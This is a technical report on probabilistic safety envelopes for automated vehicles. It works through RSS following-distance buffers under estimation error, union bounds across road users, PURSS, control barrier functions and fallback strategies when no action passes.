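The top row shows the dynamics-only envelope. A car that keeps exactly the RSS distance, calculated from its best estimates, has about a 50% chance of being too close, because the lead car is equally likely to be slower or faster than estimated.

At the measured gap of 62 m, the ego vehicle can continue if β is 0.05 or 0.01, but has to drop back if β is 0.001. Lowering β from 0.05 to 0.001 adds only 3.9 m to the buffer, and making it a thousand times smaller again adds another 4.5 m. The total is then 12.8 m, or about half a second of driving at 25 m/s. These increases are small because the normal distribution has thin tails, which real errors may not have.

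The speed error contributes 6.25 of the 7.25 m² of variance, or 86%. Halving the standard deviation of the speed would reduce the 5% buffer from 4.4 m to 2.6 m, but halving the standard deviation of the gap would reduce it only to 4.2 m. For this purpose, a sensor that measures speed directly is more useful than one that measures distance more precisely.

Two simplifications make the buffer too small. The first is ignoring the covariance of 0.25 m²/s between gap and speed left by the Kalman filter update that produced these estimates. Including it adds 2 × 2.5 × 0.25 = 1.25 m² to the variance and raises the 5% requirement from 59.8 m to 60.1 m. The second is treating the ego vehicle's own speed as exact, when the required gap rises by 5.7 m for each 1 m/s of that speed. An independent error in it with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s would have about the same effect as the covariance.

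In *Perceptual Risk-Aware Adaptive Responsibility Sensitive Safety for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Li, Wu and colleagues train a model to rate the perceptual risk of a scene, then choose the RSS parameters according to the rating. They report shorter safety margins and denser traffic within their risk limits. But changing a braking parameter doesn't always have the same effect as adding a buffer. In the running example, raising $b_{\max}$ from 8 to about 9.7 m/s² would also give a required gap of 59.8 m, but behind a stationary car it would add nothing, even though the error in the car's position would remain.

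### The linear and normal assumptions

The calculation treats braking distance as linear in speed, with a slope of 2.5 m per m/s. Braking distance actually depends on the square of speed, so this slope is exact only at 20 m/s and falls to about 2.1 at 17 m/s. The linear approximation therefore overstates how much the required gap grows when the lead car is slower than estimated, which makes the buffer slightly larger than safety requires. The excess is about 0.15 m at β = 0.05 and about 1.2 m at β = 10⁻⁶.

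Assuming normally distributed errors can also make the buffers too small. Suppose the errors have the stated standard deviations in 99 scans out of 100, but standard deviations three times as large in the remaining one. The buffer for β = 0.05 would then be too small 5.2% of the time, which hardly matters. The buffer for β = 0.001 would be too small 0.25% of the time, two and a half times as often as intended. The buffer for β = 10⁻⁶ would be too small about 570 times in a million, rather than once.

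The buffer for a moderate threshold such as 0.05 depends mostly on ordinary errors, which a test drive can measure. The errors that matter at a threshold of one in a million are so rare that the test data may contain none, so the buffer then depends on the assumed shape of the error distribution.

### One uncertain input

If only one input to the formula is uncertain, the software can replace it with a pessimistic quantile. Suppose the 62 m gap is exact and only the lead car's speed is uncertain. The 5% quantile of that speed is 18.4 m/s, which gives a required gap of 59.3 m under the RSS formula. The true required gap is larger only if the lead car is slower than 18.4 m/s, which has a probability of 5%. The result is therefore exactly the envelope for β = 0.05, without any linear approximation.

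Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, apply this to the grip of the lead vehicle's tyres. More grip means harder braking, so the dangerous mistake is to estimate the friction coefficient too low. The usual solution is to assume the highest possible value, which they set at 1.1. They compare this with two ways of using a live estimate:

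- A supervisor uses the estimate if the probability that it is too low is acceptable. Otherwise, it falls back on 1.1.
- A margin selector receives the whole error distribution and picks a friction value whose probability of being too low is within the threshold.

The simulation modelled a platoon (a close convoy) travelling at 60 to 80 km/h, with assumed distributions for weather, friction and estimation errors. The accepted probability of violation was 10⁻⁵ when a driver was supervising and 10⁻⁶ otherwise. With a reaction time of 0.1 s, the average required distance was 14.7 m for the worst-case value, 12.6 m for the supervisor and 10.6 m for the margin selector. Letting the threshold vary with supervision reduced the margin selector's distance to 10.4 m, 29% less than the worst case. With a reaction time of 0.8 s, the reduction was only 13%, because the distance driven before braking was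 a larger part of the total.

The margin selector did better because it always uses the information in the estimate, whereas the supervisor discards an estimate that fails its test. Neither improved on the worst case when the estimate was poor, for example a friction of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, because the quantile for such a strict threshold is then practically at the physical maximum.

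### The worst case inside a confidence region

With two or more uncertain inputs, a common method is to choose a region that contains the true state with high probability, and then to use the worst state in it. To get 5% overall in the running example, each input can have a one-sided bound that holds with a probability of 97.5%. These bounds are 1.96 standard deviations below the estimates, at 60.04 m for the gap and 18.04 m/s for the speed. The buffer must cover both shortfalls:

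$$1.96 \times 1 + 2.5 \times 1.96 \approx 6.9 \text{ m}$$

The required gap becomes 62.2 m, compared with 59.8 m from the direct calculation. At the measured gap of 62 m, the ego vehicle is 0.2 m short of the required gap instead of having 2.2 m to spare.

The method is safe because the true envelope can be larger than the applied one only if a bound fails. Each of the two bounds has a 2.5% chance of failing, so the chance that at least one fails is at most 5%, whether or not the errors are independent.

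The 6.9 m buffer is larger than necessary because it allows for both inputs being at their limits at once. If the errors are independent, the chance that both are beyond their bounds is one in 1,600. More often, one input is much worse than estimated while the other is close to its estimate or better, and the true envelope still fits inside the applied one. Under the normal model, the buffer has a 0.5% probability of being too small, about a tenth of what β allows.

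Dividing the 5% differently between the two inputs shortens the buffer by less than 0.2 m, even with the best split of about 3.7% for the speed and 1.3% for the gap. Groß and colleagues note that a fixed budget for each input cannot be optimal in every situation, since one input may exceed its share while another leaves its share unused. They recommend combining the uncertainties in the safe distance and then applying the threshold to the result, as the direct calculation does.

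The region can also be an ellipse. *Planning Oriented Integrated Sensing and Communication* (2025) uses one to meet a chance constraint, which requires a condition to hold with at least a stated probability. It enlarges each obstacle by the confidence ellipse of its estimated state and keeps the vehicle a safe distance from the enlarged shape. In the running example, a 95% ellipse extends 2.45 standard deviations in every direction, which gives a buffer of 6.6 m. This is still well above 4.4 m because the ellipse also excludes large but harmless errors, such as when the lead car is farther away and faster than estimated.

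*FPR* (2018), which presents a fast method for bounding a robot's collision risk along a path, notes that an upper bound can be used to select paths whose risk is below a threshold, even though it overestimates the risk, but not to find the optimal path. An envelope also tests whether risk is below a threshold. A gap that passes with an overestimated risk would also pass with the exact one, but some acceptable gaps will fail, and the ego vehicle will brake unnecessarily.

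### Repeating the worst-case calculation

Much of the excess disappears if the software checks what the worst-case envelope achieves and then adjusts the region. The following search illustrates iterative worst-case analysis in the running example, but it is not the algorithm of Bernhard and colleagues. It starts with the 97.5% bounds, computes the worst-case envelope, and then calculates the probability that the true envelope is larger. If that is below β, it tightens the bounds and tries again:

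| Bound on each input | Worst-case buffer | Probability that the true envelope is larger |
|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | 6.9 m | 0.5% |
| 95% | 5.8 m | 1.6% |
| 90% | 4.5 m | 4.8% |

The search can stop at the third row, because the result is within 0.1 m of the direct calculation. The 5% guarantee comes from the last column, which gives the probability of violation for the whole envelope. The two 90% bounds could not guarantee this by themselves, since at least one fails 19% of the time. The 4.5 m buffer also depends more on the error model than the 6.9 m buffer, because it requires a correct joint distribution of both errors rather than just two correct bounds.

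No search is needed if a single formula with a constant slope describes the envelope. But RSS also has lateral distances, a correction for cars that would overlap while braking, and a cut-off at zero, so the margin may not have a simple distribution. A worst-case calculation needs only a way to compute the envelope for a given state. The software can then estimate the remaining probability by sampling.

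### Fixed margins for a maximum error

Some methods use no probabilities. They assume that the estimation error never exceeds a stated maximum and require safety for every state possible under that limit. PURSS, an extension of RSS for perception errors, similarly considers a set of possible worlds instead of a single one.

Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty*, automate the conversion. Their software takes a formal model of a controller that assumes perfect sensing, adds a perceived state alongside the true one, and rewrites the controller so that its actions are safe for every true state consistent with the perceived one. Their example is a heater that must keep a pool between 30 and 40 °C, with a thermometer that can be wrong by up to 3 °C. If the reading is 29 °C, the original controller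 may add up to 11 °C, which would bring the water to 43 °C if it were really at 32 °C. The rewritten controller adds between 4 and 8 °C, which is safe for any true temperature from 26 to 32 °C.

The method also shows how large an error the controller can tolerate. The permitted range is 10 °C wide, so no single action is safe for all possible temperatures once the error can exceed 5 °C. Another version has an energy-saving rule that limits changes to 4 °C when the water is already within range. In that version, the largest tolerable error is 2 °C if the controller has to keep to all its original rules.

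At a measured gap of 62 m, the ego vehicle can tolerate simultaneous errors of just under 2 m in position and 2 m/s in speed. Unlike the heater, it can usually tolerate larger errors by dropping back.

A bounded-error rule is the limiting case of a probabilistic envelope, with β equal to zero. If the maximum error is a true maximum, the applied envelope is never too small. Normally distributed errors have no maximum, so the buffer grows without limit as β approaches zero. With such errors, an allowance of 2 m and 2 m/s leaves a probability of a little under 0.5% that the true envelope is larger than the applied one. This probability doesn't appear in the rule, and it changes whenever the quality of the estimates changes. Koopman and colleagues warn that bounding values at "worst" cases that are only probably true "simply buries the problem".

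The lead car's speed has a physical lower bound of zero because the car is driving forwards. An ego vehicle that ignored the speed estimate would have to assume that the lead car was stationary, and would need 80.35 m plus 4.75 m for the gap error at β = 10⁻⁶, or about 85 m in total. With the estimate, it needs 68.1 m at the same threshold, which is 17 m less, provided that the normal distribution holds far into its tail.

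Kobayashi and colleagues leave the use of probabilities to future work. Their approach remains attractive where engineers can justify a hard limit, because it keeps the form of a proof, though the proof depends on whether the limit is real.

### Several road users

On a busy road, the ego vehicle has to respect an envelope for each road user, and β should limit the probability that any of them is too small. The union bound provides a simple way to do this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities:

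$$P(\text{any envelope too small}) \le \beta_1 + \beta_2 + \dots + \beta_n$$

If the shares $\beta_1$ to $\beta_n$ add up to β, the whole scene meets the threshold. With three road users and β = 0.05, an equal share is about 0.0167, which raises the lead car's buffer from 4.4 m to 5.7 m and the required gap from 59.8 m to 61.1 m. With ten road users, each share is 0.005 and the required gap is 62.3 m, so the ego vehicle would have to drop back from 62 m even if the other nine were far away.

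Equal shares are wasteful in such a scene. A car 200 m away uses almost none of its share, and the software can give the rest to closer road users. It can also add up the violation probabilities at the current positions. Suppose these are 0.7% for the lead car, 0.4% for a car behind and 2% for a van in the next lane. The total of 3.1% is within the 5% limit, but with equal shares the van would have failed the test because its 2% exceeds 1.67%.

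The union bound holds however the errors are related. If the errors for the three road users are independent, equal shares give a true probability of violation of 4.9%, only slightly below the bound. If the errors always occur together, for example because one misaligned sensor affects all three estimates, the true probability could be as low as 1.7%, and the envelopes are larger than necessary.

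For a single road user, RSS defines a situation as dangerous only if the longitudinal and lateral distances are both too small. The probability that both are too small cannot exceed the probability that a given one of them is. The vehicle can therefore stay within a road user's share of the maximum violation probability by making just one of the distances large enough, without dividing the share between them.

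The same arithmetic can reserve a share of the risk for other kinds of failure. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) sets aside part of a robot's total risk for situations in which its vision-language model (an AI model that interprets images and text) cannot detect hazards reliably. It limits the risk in all other situations to the remainder and combines the two with a union bound.

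The buffer covers only errors in estimated position and speed, so a car would need a similar one for road users it fails to detect. *Safer Than Perception* (Fränzle and Hein, 2024) reports that detection rates often drop below two thirds in poor visibility. If there is even a 1% chance that the tracker has missed a car, choosing β = 10⁻⁶ for the cars it has detected does little for overall safety.

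Fränzle and Hein suggest that a decision can be more reliable than the detections behind it, because some detection errors don't change the decision. To recognise that the lane is blocked, the software needs to detect only part of the obstacle, and it can mistake a bin for a parked car. Concluding that the oncoming lane is empty is harder, because a single missed car makes the conclusion wrong. Their method rewrites such conditions so that the probability of wrongly permitting a manoeuvre stays below a set limit, while permitting it as often as possible when it is safe. A probabilistic envelope applies the same approach to distances, seeking the shortest gap that keeps the probability of violation within the limit β.

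### One instant or a whole plan

A threshold of 0.05 means different things depending on the period it covers. Suppose the ego vehicle stays exactly at the edge of its 5% envelope for one second and updates its estimates ten times. If the errors were independent between updates, the probability of at least one violation would be 40%. If the error stayed the same throughout, the probability would be 5%. A tracker carries much of its error over from one scan to the next, so the actual probability is somewhere in between. Groß and colleagues list this dependence between time steps as an open issue.

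The union bound also applies here. Keeping the probability of a violation in any of the ten updates below 5% means allowing 0.5% for each, which raises the required gap to 62.3 m, the same as for ten road users. A plan that covers several seconds must allow an even smaller probability at each instant, and the lead car's position also becomes harder to predict.

Some cruise-control designs therefore relax the requirement for later instants. *Energy-efficient Reactive and Predictive Connected Cruise Control* (2022) requires a 99% probability that the predicted gap is safe at the start of its plan and lowers this steadily to 50% after ten seconds. At 50% the buffer is zero, and the controller relies on the average prediction. *Microsimulation of Energy and Flow Effects from Optimal Automated Driving* (2019) uses the same range and explains that high probabilities late in the plan would greatly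 increase the required gap and spread traffic out. A planner that replans continually will have better information before those later instants arrive, but the plan as a whole no longer has a low stated probability of violation.

*Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) instead defines safety over a whole period. The user chooses a number of time steps and a maximum probability of failure, such as 5%. The probability that the vehicle becomes unsafe even once during those steps must not exceed this limit, however many times the software updates its estimates.

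## How an envelope limits the planner's actions

A planner chooses accelerations and steering inputs, so the software has to convert the envelope's distances into limits on those inputs in every planning cycle. Several conversion rules exist, and in car-following the choice of rule matters about as much as the choice of β.

### From distances to an action set

The conversion has four steps:

1. For each road user, the software computes the required distances from the state estimate and adds the buffer for that road user's share of β.
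2. It turns the distances into limits. A car ahead limits how hard the ego vehicle may accelerate, and a car alongside limits how fast it may move sideways.
3. It keeps only the actions that satisfy every limit.
4. It looks up the planner's choice in what remains. If the choice is there, the ego vehicle carries it out. If not, a filter replaces it.

Suppose the ego vehicle is following the lead car while a van drives straight ahead in the next lane, 1 m to the side. With the lateral RSS parameters used earlier, the ego vehicle may drift towards the van at up to 0.34 m/s. If the estimate of the sideways gap has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, a 5% buffer takes up 0.16 m of the gap and lowers the limit to 0.21 m/s. The lead car also limits how hard the ego vehicle may accelerate, so the envelope may rule out both parts of a plan to speed up and move over.

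*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two designs for the last step. A minimally invasive filter picks the allowed action closest to the planner's choice. A switching filter hands control to a backup policy, such as emergency braking, when the vehicle gets too near the edge of the safe region. Advanced systems typically use the first for small corrections and the second only when the first finds no solution.

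For whole manoeuvres, the limit is a yes-or-no condition. Fränzle and Hein give the example of a car that mounts the footpath to let an emergency vehicle through. The car may do so only if an emergency vehicle is close behind, no pedestrian or cyclist is in the space it would enter, no obstacle is on the way there, and visibility is good enough to check these conditions. Otherwise, the planner cannot choose the manoeuvre.

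### Two rules for the same gap

In the car-following case, let the planner choose between six accelerations: −5, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 m/s².

Under RSS, the permitted actions depend only on the present distance. While the distance is safe, the planner may choose any of the six accelerations. Once it is unsafe, the proper response requires the ego vehicle to brake at 5 m/s² or harder after the response time. The measured gap of 62 m is longer than the 55.35 m required by the dynamics-only envelope and the 59.8 m required for β = 0.05, so all six accelerations are allowed in both cases. For β = 0.001 and β = 10⁻⁶, the required gaps are 63.7 m and 68.1 m, which are longer than the measured gap, so only −5 m/s² is allowed.

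A look-ahead rule instead asks where each action leads. Assume that the lead car holds its speed for one second while the ego vehicle accelerates at $a$. The ego vehicle's speed is then 25 + $a$ and the gap is 57 − $a$/2. Subtracting the RSS distance for the new speed gives the margin after one second:

$$m(a) = 1.65 - 6.2\,a - 0.1\,a^2$$

The speed error now counts for more. If the lead car is 1 m/s slower than estimated, the required gap is 2.5 m longer, as before, and the actual gap also shrinks by an extra 1 m during the second. The margin's standard deviation is therefore

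$$\sqrt{1^2 + 3.5^2} \approx 3.64 \text{ m}$$

This makes the buffers 6.0 m for β = 0.05, 11.2 m for β = 0.001 and 17.3 m for β = 10⁻⁶. Here β applies to the instant at the end of the second.

| Acceleration (m/s²) | Gap after 1 s | Required gap | Margin | Probability of violation | Allowed under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 59.5 m | 29.35 m | 30.15 m | below 10⁻¹⁵ | all four envelopes |
| −2 | 58.0 m | 44.35 m | 13.65 m | 0.009% | dynamics-only, 0.05, 0.001 |
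| −1 | 57.5 m | 49.75 m | 7.75 m | 1.7% | dynamics-only, 0.05 |
| 0 | 57.0 m | 55.35 m | 1.65 m | 33% | dynamics-only |
| 1 | 56.5 m | 61.15 m | −4.65 m | 90% | none |
| 2 | 56.0 m | 67.15 m | −11.15 m | 99.9% | none |

The dynamics-only envelope leaves the planner four actions, and the probabilistic envelopes leave it three, two and one. The dynamics-only envelope lets the ego vehicle hold its speed, even though this has a one-in-three chance of ending in a violation.

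A strict threshold forces harder braking here partly because the planner must choose from a short list of accelerations. If the planner could choose any value, the highest allowed acceleration would be 0.27 m/s² for the dynamics-only envelope, and −0.71, −1.59 and −2.64 m/s² for the other three. At β = 10⁻⁶ the ego vehicle needs to brake at only 2.6 m/s², but the list has nothing between −2 and −5 m/s², so it must brake at 5 m/s² or more.

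The number of road users also affects which accelerations the envelope allows. If ten road users share β = 0.05 equally, the lead car's share is 0.005 and its buffer is 9.4 m, which rules out an acceleration of −1 m/s².

At β = 0.05, the proper response lets the planner accelerate at 2 m/s², while the look-ahead rule calls for gentle braking straight away. Accelerating would use up the remaining 2.2 m of room in about 0.13 s, and the ego vehicle would soon have to brake at 5 m/s². This is safe because the RSS distance already allows for half a second of such acceleration, but it would be unpleasant for passengers.

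At β = 0.001 the look-ahead rule is more lenient than RSS. The ego vehicle is already 1.7 m too close, so RSS requires hard braking. The look-ahead rule allows −2 m/s² because that restores the distance within a second if the lead car doesn't brake. If the lead car braked at 8 m/s² while the ego vehicle held its speed for the full second, the margin would fall to about −18 m. The look-ahead rule therefore depends on frequent rechecking. The RSS proof doesn't cover it, because that proof requires the proper response from the moment the distance becomes unsafe.

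### PURSS: safe in every credible state

In *PURSS* (2020), Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues bring uncertainty into the action set directly. The name stands for perceptual uncertainty-aware RSS. Instead of one best guess, the perception software supplies a credible set, which contains the true state with a stated confidence. RSS then determines the safe actions for each state in the set, and the vehicle may use only those that appear every time:

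$$\text{Safe}(S) = \bigcap_{s \in S} \text{Safe}(s)$$

Here $S$ is the credible set and Safe($s$) contains the actions that RSS allows in state $s$. If the true state is in $S$, every action in the intersection is safe, so each of these actions is safe with probability at least equal to the confidence level. The probability can be higher because an action may also be safe in states outside $S$.

Salay and colleagues use β for this confidence, but in this report β is the largest accepted probability of violation. Their β of 0.95 corresponds to a β of 0.05 here, and raising their β makes the vehicle more cautious.

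For following distance, the method replaces each number in the RSS formula with an interval. If the lead car's speed is 30 m/s with a variance of 1 m²/s², the interval is 29 to 31 m/s at 68% confidence and 28 to 32 m/s at 95%. The wider interval includes lower speeds for the lead car, so the required distance is longer. This extra caution may slow the vehicle's progress, a trade-off the paper leaves to future work.

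The intersection can rule out more actions than the threshold requires. In the car-following case with 95% intervals, the lead car in the worst credible state is 1.96 m closer and 1.96 m/s slower than estimated. After a one-second look-ahead, this reduces the margin by 8.8 m and rules out an acceleration of −1 m/s², although that action's probability of violation was only 1.7% in the direct calculation. As with worst-case buffers, this happens because both errors are unlikely to reach their limits at once.

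PURSS can also handle uncertainty about what an object is. Czarnecki's *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving* sorts the possible states of the lane into a hierarchy. The lane is either free or obstructed, and an obstruction is either static or a vehicle driving ahead. The automated vehicle continues if the lane is free, stops for a static obstruction, and follows a vehicle ahead. If the software is sure enough that something is there but not sure what, the automated vehicle has to take an action that suits both kinds of obstruction.

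Different decisions can then have different error limits. In Czarnecki's example, the limit for recognising whether the lane is obstructed is 10⁻⁹, with the distance correct to within 5 cm, at all times within the vehicle's operating conditions. For telling a moving vehicle from a static obstacle, the limit is 10⁻⁴, with tolerances of 25 cm and 0.5 m/s, and the software has to meet it only 90% of the time. These requirements can be looser because a failure makes the car stop when it could have followed the other vehicle. Czarnecki also concludes that machine learning can't currently be assured to the level collision avoidance needs, and sees it as useful for reducing longer-term risks in advance.

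*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) applies a similar principle to decisions based on a whole history of observations. The method uses labelled data to estimate how often perception misreads each state, and puts a confidence interval around each rate. At run time, it keeps a conservative set of beliefs about the true state that fit the observations so far, and a shield blocks actions that could be unsafe. If the true error rates lie within the intervals, every action the shield allows meets a stated lower bound on safety over a limited number of steps. In four case studies, the method improved safety over existing methods.

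### Errors that change the action set

PURSS also provides a test for whether a perception error matters. Hoss and colleagues explain that an error creates a potential risk if the estimated state allows an action that the true state forbids. Any other error is harmless by this standard, even if it is large.

Take the dynamics-only envelope with the one-second look-ahead, which allows −5, −2, −1 and 0 m/s² when the estimated speed of the lead car is 20 m/s:

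- If the true speed is 21 m/s, the same four actions are safe, so the error has no effect.
- If it is 22 m/s, accelerating at 1 m/s² would also have been safe. The error costs the ego vehicle a little progress.
- If it is 19 m/s, holding speed is no longer safe, but the software still allows it. This error is dangerous, although it is half the size of the previous one.

With β = 0.05, the planner cannot choose to hold its speed. The three remaining actions are safe as long as the lead car is travelling at least 17.7 m/s and the gap estimate is right, so the buffer covers errors of up to 2.3 m/s in the lead car's estimated speed.

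The test needs only the RSS rules and the assumption that the planner obeys them, so a perception team can keep its test results when the planner changes. An earlier method by Salay and co-workers needed the planner's full policy. It measured how much an error could increase the worst-case harm, for example if the software mistook a pedestrian for a cyclist and drove less cautiously.

However, the test treats unnecessary caution as safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also count "safety-critical ghosts", where the software detects a danger that doesn't exist. A phantom pedestrian can make the vehicle brake suddenly in front of a following car. RSS makes the following driver responsible for keeping enough distance, but a crash can still happen.

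### Control barrier functions

With a continuous range of accelerations and steering angles, the software can't test actions one by one. A control barrier function turns the envelope into an inequality that it can solve for the input. The function, usually written $h$, is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. In the car-following case, the margin $m$ can play this role. The condition is that the margin may shrink only at a rate proportional to what is left of it:

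$$\dot m \ge -\kappa\, m$$

Here $\dot m$ is the rate of change of the margin, and the constant κ sets how quickly the ego vehicle may approach the edge. At the edge, $m$ is zero, so the margin may not shrink. If the vehicle always meets this condition, it never leaves the safe region.

While the lead car holds its speed, the gap closes at 5 m/s, and every 1 m/s² of acceleration makes the required gap grow by a further 5.7 m/s. With κ = 1 per second, the inequality becomes

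$$-5 - 5.7\,a \ge -6.65 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a \le 0.29 \text{ m/s}^2$$

This nearly matches the 0.27 m/s² from the look-ahead rule. In Zheng and colleagues' version for software that works in time steps, the margin may lose at most a fixed share of its value per step. The look-ahead rule is the special case in which the margin may lose all of its value. If it could lose only half in one second, at least 3.3 m would have to remain, and the vehicle would no longer be allowed to hold its speed.

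With the RSS parameters used here, the inequality always has a solution when the states are known. If the ego vehicle brakes at 5 m/s², its margin grows by 3.5 m every second even while the lead car brakes at 8 m/s².

With measurement error, the vehicle has to satisfy the inequality for the true state while computing it from the estimate, a problem described in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026). The usual remedy is to add a term that makes the inequality stricter. In the car-following case, the speed error affects both the margin and the rate at which the gap closes. With κ = 1 per second, the combined standard deviation is 3.64 m/s, the same as in the look-ahead rule. The highest allowed acceleration falls from 0.29 m/s² to −0.76 m/s² for β = 0.05 and to −2.75 m/s² for β = 10⁻⁶.

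Researchers choose the extra term in different ways. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) presents a version that guarantees safety despite imperfect measurements. The researchers tested it on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera. This approach requires a known bound on the error. For errors of up to 2 m in position and 2 m/s in speed, the ego vehicle would have to brake at about 1.3 m/s².

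Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, object that a measurement-robust function may not exist even where an ordinary barrier function does. Their alternative doesn't need the error bound in advance. They treat an error in the estimate as an error in the control input. In the car-following case, overestimating the gap by 1 m and the lead car's speed by 1 m/s makes the filter permit 0.79 m/s² too much acceleration. They add a term that fully compensates for input errors up to a chosen size. Larger errors can take the vehicle outside the safe region, but only by a limited amount, which engineers can calculate if they know the error bound. Whenever an ordinary barrier function exists, their version does too, provided the control input has no limits. A car's brakes have limits, so this guarantee doesn't apply to cars.

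*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) argues that bounded errors are uncommon in practice, since a Kalman filter can produce errors without a fixed maximum, and that assuming them is overly conservative. Some newer methods therefore use the error's distribution. *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (2026) calculates how measurement noise affects the barrier function, using the same linear approximation used above for the margin, and then adds a safety margin proportional to the resulting standard deviation. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation* (Lin and Egerstedt, 2026) accounts for noise in both the motion and the measurements, and proves a bound on the probability of staying safe over a finite time.

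### When a perception failure justifies a safety manoeuvre

The buffers and inequalities above assume that perception basically works and its errors are small. If the camera misses a car, the vehicle may need a safety manoeuvre such as an emergency stop. But perception failures are so frequent that stopping for each one would make the vehicle useless. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test for which failures justify such a manoeuvre.

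The test begins after a monitor has detected a failure, for example because the radar reports a car that the camera doesn't show. The software constructs a plausible alternative scene that includes the missing car. It then predicts many possible futures for both scenes, assuming that the ego vehicle follows its current plan, and gives each future a cost that rises with danger. The relative scenario risk is

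$$R = P(B > \theta \mid A \le \theta)$$

where $A$ is the cost in the perceived scene and $B$ the cost in the alternative. The threshold θ is a high quantile of $A$, so it adapts to the situation. If a car is cutting in dangerously and perception has tracked it correctly, both scenes are equally dangerous. A simultaneous error about a distant cyclist then adds little risk and triggers nothing.

Because $R$ is estimated from random samples and the dependence between $A$ and $B$ is unknown, the method computes a lower bound on $R$ that holds with a chosen confidence. It triggers the manoeuvre only if this bound exceeds a set level, so the evidence that the failure matters has to be strong. With 1,000 samples per scene, 90% confidence, a risk level of 0.9 and θ at the 95% quantile, the software finds the cost that about 99% of the perceived futures don't exceed, and triggers the manoeuvre if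 fewer than about 6% of the alternative futures stay within it.

Antonante and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated scenarios with failures they had inserted, such as missed cars, phantom obstacles and wrong speeds. The ego vehicle crashed in 24 of them. With its best settings, the method raised an alarm in 22 of those 24 and in 5 of the 76 harmless ones. A worst-case method, which assumed all road users would try to collide, raised an alarm in 23 of the crashes but in about 71 of the harmless scenarios. The new method's F1 score, which combines missed and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.86, compared with 0.39 for the worst-case method and 0.43 for one based on collision probability.

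The first alarm came 4.72 s before the crash on average (median 3.03 s), which is usually enough time to brake. The calculation averaged 0.29 s on a powerful desktop computer. That is slow for software that updates ten times a second, but most of that time was spent predicting trajectories, and faster predictors exist.

The tests covered only the last stage of the method. Antonante and colleagues created the alternative scenes by adding a little noise to the true state, so the software was given nearly correct information about what perception had missed. In a real vehicle, the monitor would first have to detect the failure and identify its cause.

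They also criticise the envelope of Bernhard and colleagues for not considering what other road users will do next. That omission is deliberate in RSS. The two methods could work together. The envelope would cover ordinary errors in position and speed, and the risk test would cover failures that a buffer can't handle.

### When no action passes

A strict threshold can leave the action set empty. Suppose a car cuts in 45 m ahead of the ego vehicle, with the same speeds and errors as in the running example. Under the look-ahead rule, braking at 5 m/s² leaves a margin of 13.15 m. That is enough for β = 0.001, but β = 10⁻⁶ requires 17.3 m, so none of the six actions passes.

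The set can also become empty without any change on the road. If the standard deviation of the lead car's speed rises from 1 to 2 m/s, perhaps because of spray from the wheels, the buffer for β = 10⁻⁶ grows to 33.6 m. At the original gap of 62 m, even the hardest braking leaves only 30.15 m, which is less than the buffer.

Limits from different road users can also conflict, although the RSS rules avoid this where all lanes run the same way.

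The set can be empty even when no crash is imminent. After the cut-in at 45 m, braking at 5 m/s² has a probability of violation of about 0.015%, which is small but above one in a million. A sensible planner would still brake, because braking has the lowest probability of violation. The proper response does this automatically because it prescribes an action instead of testing outcomes, while other methods need an explicit fallback.

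One option, used in fail-safe planning, is to continue the last verified plan, which ends in a safe stop. Backup barrier functions build a similar guarantee into the inequality. They keep the vehicle in states from which a fixed backup policy, such as full braking, can still keep it safe, so the filter always has at least one action left. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends this to estimated states and limited control inputs. It requires the estimated state to stay inside a smaller region, chosen so that the true state is still in the safe one. Zheng and colleagues point out that a single fixed backup policy usually can't use the whole safe region. For example, a car whose only backup is braking must avoid situations it could escape by swerving.

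If the vehicle can't safely continue its journey, it should reach a minimal risk condition, such as being stopped on the hard shoulder. Zheng and colleagues define a valid fail-safe policy as one that reaches this condition in finite time, keeps the vehicle safe on the way and then keeps it there. Some fallbacks hardly use sensors, because the sensors may have failed. In one system in their review, the car performs a "blind safe stop" using only its wheel-speed and steering sensors. Other systems place imaginary obstacles where the vehicle can no longer see. Most of these methods assume that the software recognises the fault immediately, although real faults often develop gradually.

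A planner can also try to avoid such situations by using branching plans. These start with a shared part and then split into separate continuations, for example one for a car cutting in and one for it staying in its lane. The ego vehicle carries out the shared part and commits to a branch only when it knows which case applies. As long as both branches end in a state from which a backup works, the vehicle has a backup available in either case. The guarantee covers only the cases that the planner has included, and the calculation becomes harder with every additional road user.

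### A pipeline designed to stay feasible

Planners that put chance constraints directly into their optimisation have a known weakness: they can be left with no permitted actions. The uncertainty in their predictions grows with each second they look ahead, and eventually the required clearance may exceed the width of the road. In *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, Xu, Park and colleagues (2026) handle the probabilities before the planning stage. Their planner receives a region in which it may drive and has no chance constraints.

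At an intersection, the pipeline estimates how likely the other car is to go straight, turn left or turn right, and predicts a path with growing uncertainty for each option. It finds the closest approach between each path and the ego vehicle, and calculates the probability of a collision there from the miss distance and the standard deviation in that direction. If that probability is at most 1% for the other car's most likely option, the ego vehicle may use its whole lane. Otherwise, the pipeline marks the area that the other car will sweep and limits the ego vehicle to a rectangle that ends before it.

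A rectangle is convex, so a straight path from the ego vehicle to a goal stays inside the rectangle if both are inside it. A barrier-function filter then keeps the vehicle within the four edges. Acceleration changes position only through speed, so the inequality for the front edge includes both the remaining distance and the current speed. For example, if both constants in that inequality are 1 per second, a car moving at 6 m/s must brake at 2 m/s² or harder when it is 10 m from the edge.

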